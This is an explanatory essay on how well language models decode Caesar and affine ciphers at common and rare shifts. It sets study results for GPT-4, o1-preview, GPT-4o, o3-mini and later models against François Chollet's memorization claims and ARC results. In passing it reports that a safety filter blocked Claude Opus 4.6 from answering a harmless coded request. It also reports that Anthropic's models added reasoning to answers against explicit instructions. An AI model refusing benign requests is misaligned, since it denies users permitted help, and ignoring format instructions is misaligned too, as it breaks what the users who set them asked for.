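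This reply is a persuasive criticism of how well GPT-4 generalized, but it is a weaker claim than Chollet's statement on the podcast that the model encodes only specific cases. Later in the same interview, he agreed that LLMs have "some degree of generalization", because they must compress what they learn into a limited number of parameters, but argued that they generalize only to problems close to their training data. GPT-4's cipher results fit that description better than they fit the idea that the model stores a separate table for each shift.

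## How have later models done, and what does their success show?

GPT-4's sharp divide between three shifts and the other 22 did not last long. In September 2024, a month after Chollet's keynote, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, meaning an LLM trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. The best reasoning models now decode text at nearly any shift. There is much less evidence about models that answer at once, but the available results look more like the pattern Chollet described.

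### o1-preview at shifts of 12 and 13

McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview on text encoded with a shift of 12, which is rare, and a shift of 13, which is common. GPT-4 had done far better with 13. On likely sentences, o1-preview did about equally well with both.

The gap came back when the text was harder to guess. On sentences of medium and low probability, o1-preview did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. McCoy's group suspected that the easy sentences had hidden the effect of frequency, because a model that gets nearly everything right has no room to do better on the more common shift.

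o1-preview used far more tokens in its chain of thought for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13, even where its accuracy was almost the same. Counting can't explain this, since a shift of 12 needs one step fewer per letter. Perhaps the model could recall more of the answer at 13 and had to work more of it out at 12, but nobody outside OpenAI could check, because OpenAI reported how many tokens each chain of thought contained but did not let users read it.

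McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the preference for likely text might survive the new training. The model still generates its chain of thought word by word, as any LLM does. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and favour one that ends in a plausible sentence.

For o1-preview, the shift therefore affected how long the model worked and how often it got odd sentences right, but no longer determined whether the model could decode anything.

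### GPT-4o with and without written steps

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, wanted a test that models could not pass by having seen the answers in training. They chose the Caesar cipher because anyone can use it to encode an endless supply of new text. They asked models to encode and decode 25 short English phrases, such as "good deeds bring joy", and 25 strings of random letters, using shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12, which include the 3 and 9 from Chollet's podcast example.

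The only model with much success was GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4 that is not a reasoning model. They ran it in December 2024 with several prompts. These are its scores on the English phrases, with encoding and decoding combined:

| Prompt | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 | Shift 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in any form | 82% | 40% | 34% | 36% |
| Give only the final text | 64% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
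| Write a lookup table, then the text | 80% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

When the prompt asked only for the final text, GPT-4o usually succeeded with a shift of 3 and nearly always failed with a shift of 9, as Chollet had said LLMs do.

The overall scores for free-form answers don't show that GPT-4o did much better at decoding than at encoding. When decoding, it wrote out every letter and got 100% of the phrases right at a shift of 3, 80% at 6 and 68% at 9. When encoding, it gave the answer straight away and scored 64%, 0% and 0% at the same shifts.

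Decoding random letters gives a cleaner comparison, because the model can't guess an English phrase. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps on this task, it scored 28% at a shift of 3, 40% at 6 and 32% at 9. With only 25 strings at each shift, these scores differ by at most three strings. The common shift of 3 therefore gave GPT-4o no visible advantage.

GPT-4o nearly always produced a lookup table in valid form, and every valid table was correct, whatever the text. But it usually failed to apply the table it had just written. Musawi and Lu also asked it to write a Python function and give the answer. When they ran the functions, every one produced the right text at every shift, but GPT-4o's own answers were no better than with the other prompts.

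Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorized the tables and the code. That may be true, but it doesn't support Chollet's claim that models store only specific cases. A Caesar function normally takes the shift as an input, so a model that has memorized one has memorized the general form, which in Chollet's terms is a program template. GPT-4o could write this template but could not reliably carry it out without spelling out each letter, and 50 solved examples at the same shift made almost no difference.

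The same study includes two reasoning models, but its evidence on them is weak. QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly encoded 20% of the English phrases at a shift of 3 and 8% at shifts of 6 and 9. Musawi and Lu had capped its output at 1,024 tokens. When it decoded random letters, it often flagged its answer as possibly wrong because the result wasn't English, and it ran out of tokens before giving a final answer.

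They tried DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese reasoning model, on a single string, "rakibo zlmqwe", at a shift of 3. R1 decoded it correctly but failed in all five attempts to encode it. In four, it swapped two neighbouring letters, and in the other it got one letter wrong. Since 3 is among the most common shifts, these errors look like copying slips and are not evidence of whether R1 knew the method.

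### Models that answer at once

*Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (Finke, March 2025) tested what models can decode without written reasoning. The prompt did not give the shift, and it told the model to reply with only the decoded message. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could work out and undo small shifts under these conditions, but it succeeded less often as the shift moved further from zero in either direction.

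The result resembles Chollet's claim, but the test differs from an ordinary Caesar cipher. Finke shifted each character's number in Unicode, the standard list of the world's written characters, and did not wrap around after Z. A letter near the end of the alphabet therefore turns into a punctuation mark or a less familiar character. Finke used only six messages for each shift. Near zero, the common shifts are also the small ones, so the decline is consistent with either a lack of examples or a growing number of counting errors.

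One result fits neither explanation. A shift of 118,784 turns English letters into symbols from Byzantine musical notation. Few people can ever have posted messages in this code, yet decoding was almost perfect. It failed at shifts one or two places larger, except that GPT-4o kept some ability at one place larger.

Finke found a possible reason in the way models split up text. In a tokenizer that OpenAI has published, nearly all the symbols in the relevant range become three tokens. The first two are always the same, and the third goes up by one with each letter of the alphabet. A model could ignore the first two and treat the third as a disguised letter. As Finke says, this is only a hint, because a model has no direct access to its tokens' numbers. Still, the example shows that a model can fail at one shift and succeed at another for reasons unrelated to how often people use either shift.

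A search found no 2026 test of leading models at all 25 shifts without written reasoning. The version of Chollet's claim closest to what he said on the podcast therefore has not been thoroughly tested on recent models. The closest test is still Musawi and Lu's run of GPT-4o at four shifts.

### Reasoning models across all the shifts

For models that do write out their steps, the best evidence comes from *Strategy-Induct*, which appeared in May 2026 but tested models from early 2025 or before. Each model had to decode 25 seven-letter words at each of the 25 shifts, 625 words in all. The simplest prompt included instructions to work step by step and not to use code.

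With that prompt, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B got under 1% right, the much larger Llama 3.1 405B got 44%, and GPT-4o got 80%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got between 94% and 98%, depending on its effort setting.

The paper doesn't give a score for each shift, but its error totals limit how low those scores could be. At its highest setting, o3-mini made only ten errors, so it decoded at least 15 of the 25 words at every shift. GPT-4o made 128 errors, so it could have scored zero at no more than five shifts. The test used only likely words, however, so it doesn't show how well o3-mini would have handled the unlikely text that o1-preview had trouble with.

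A different prompt, with an instruction to devise a strategy before solving each problem, cut o3-mini's score from 98% to 25%, mostly because the model put its answers in the wrong format. Someone who saw only the lower score might conclude that o3-mini couldn't do the cipher.

Some later tests provide little evidence about rare shifts. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, sent several chatbots one coded message asking them to call its writer Christopher. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google did so, while a safety filter stopped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from replying. But the message used a shift of 13, which is common, so Chollet's account also predicts success. The "instant" models from OpenAI and DeepSeek also reasoned before answering. OpenAI's spent seven seconds and DeepSeek's spent 21, going through the message letter by letter.

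Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), in *GardenBench*, went beyond ordinary shifts. Their benchmark runs a set of small tasks on leading models every day or every few days, and ten of the tasks are ciphers. Each prompt gives a rule for turning one letter into another. One example is f(x) = 25 − x, which reverses the alphabet. Others have the form

f(x) = (ax + b) mod 26

The Caesar cipher is the special case of the affine cipher, ax + b (mod 26), in which a is 1 and b is the shift. Allowing other values of a gives 312 usable rules instead of 26, and few of them are likely to be common on the internet. In some tasks the shift also changes with a letter's position in the word, so no single table of 26 letters will decode the text.

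In the second half of August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two DeepSeek models solved 99%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 85%. Command R+, which Cohere released in the same month as Chollet's keynote, solved none.

Claude Fable 5 scored 15%, which is hard to believe for a leading model that got 76% on the benchmark's logic puzzles. The benchmark marks an answer wrong if it contains any extra text, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report that Anthropic's models often added their reasoning despite instructions not to. It is unclear how much of the low score this explains.

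The benchmark is also limited as evidence about Chollet's claim because it doesn't compare common rules with rare ones, and it forbids explanations in the reply but not hidden reasoning beforehand. The prompt supplies the rule, as Prabhakar's number prompt did, so a high score shows that a model can apply an unfamiliar rule when it is stated, which GPT-4 could seldom do with letters.

### Why did the scores improve?

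Later models' success could come from the case-by-case patching that Chollet had predicted. It could also come from seeing more text about ciphers in training, or from carrying out a general procedure in writing.

The results are hard to explain by patching in its narrowest form, in which somebody supplied worked answers for a few more shifts. A model patched for a shift of 9 should be able to answer directly, but GPT-4o got 4% at that shift when it gave only the final text and did far better when it wrote out the letters. The model and its training were the same in both cases, so writing out the letters must account for the difference. A few patched shifts also couldn't produce o3-mini's results across all 25 shifts, or success on rules in which the shift changes from letter to letter.

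Patching in a broader sense is harder to rule out. GPT-4o wrote out its steps when decoding but not when encoding, and Musawi and Lu took this as a sign that its training had concentrated on decoding. A general procedure should work in both directions, since encoding only reverses the sign of n. Writing out the steps in only one direction looks like something the model picked up from examples of one kind of question. Among the findings in these studies, this one best supports Chollet's prediction that a repaired model will fail on a variation the repair did not cover.

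A company that trains a model on worked examples of Caesar-cipher decoding may teach it a method that works at every shift. In that case, the model succeeds at shifts that were rare in its training because it uses a general method it learned from the extra training. Companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how many worked examples there were or which shifts they covered.

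The case against pure memorization is strongest when the task is new. Musawi and Lu point out that the cipher would work just as well with a made-up alphabet, as long as the prompt states it, though they did not try this. If a prompt put the 26 letters in a random order and asked for a shift of 9, tables learned for the normal alphabet would be useless, and so would familiarity with a shift of 13. A model that had learned to find a letter and count along from it could do the same with the new order. If reasoning models did about as well at every shift with the scrambled alphabet as with the normal one, it would be very hard to argue that their success came from case-by-case patching.

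The o1-preview results suggest that memory still plays some part in how reasoning models decode these ciphers. A model that only applied an exact rule would not use more tokens for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13, or fail more often on unlikely sentences. Nobody has repeated that comparison across newer reasoning models, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains.

### How Chollet's view changed

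Chollet changed his mind about some models within months of the keynote, because of ARC results rather than ciphers. On 20 December 2024 he announced that o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, had scored 75.7% on one of the ARC Prize's test sets, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5%. In remarks collected on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Chollet called this a surprising and important jump and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that no GPT model had before.

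He also offered an explanation, which he called speculation. He thought that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, each describing steps that might solve the puzzle, with some kind of evaluator guiding the search. He was now crediting o3 with a form of program synthesis, in which a chain of thought is a program written in ordinary language and o3 succeeds at new problems by "generating and executing its own programs".

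This did not require Chollet to withdraw what he had said about earlier models, because he distinguished o3 from them. He contrasted it with "single-generation LLMs", which he said still struggled with novelty, and described the base LLM as the part of o3 that guides the search. Willison doubted that o3 was an LLM at all, but Chollet did not go that far.

The distinction is reasonable but not sharp. GPT-4 and GPT-4o can also write out a chain of thought, and when they did, they could decode text at rare shifts. If a chain of thought counts as a program, then these models were running programs too, at least when a prompt led them to. Chollet thought o3 added the search for a program that nobody had shown it. The cipher hardly requires that search, because tutorials on the cipher explain the method.

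On 6 January 2025, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1, the original set of puzzles, shows that a system has "non-zero fluid intelligence", the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and so has something beyond "pure memorized skill". He added that passing shows rather little about how intelligent the system is. He had already said that o3 was not artificial general intelligence, because it still failed at some very easy tasks, and he expected it to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles.

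None of these remarks mentions the cipher. In an October 2025 comment about learning, Chollet wrote that to really understand a concept, a person has to invent it for themselves in some way. If that applies to models too, a model that learned the cipher from people's explanations doesn't really understand it, however well it decodes.
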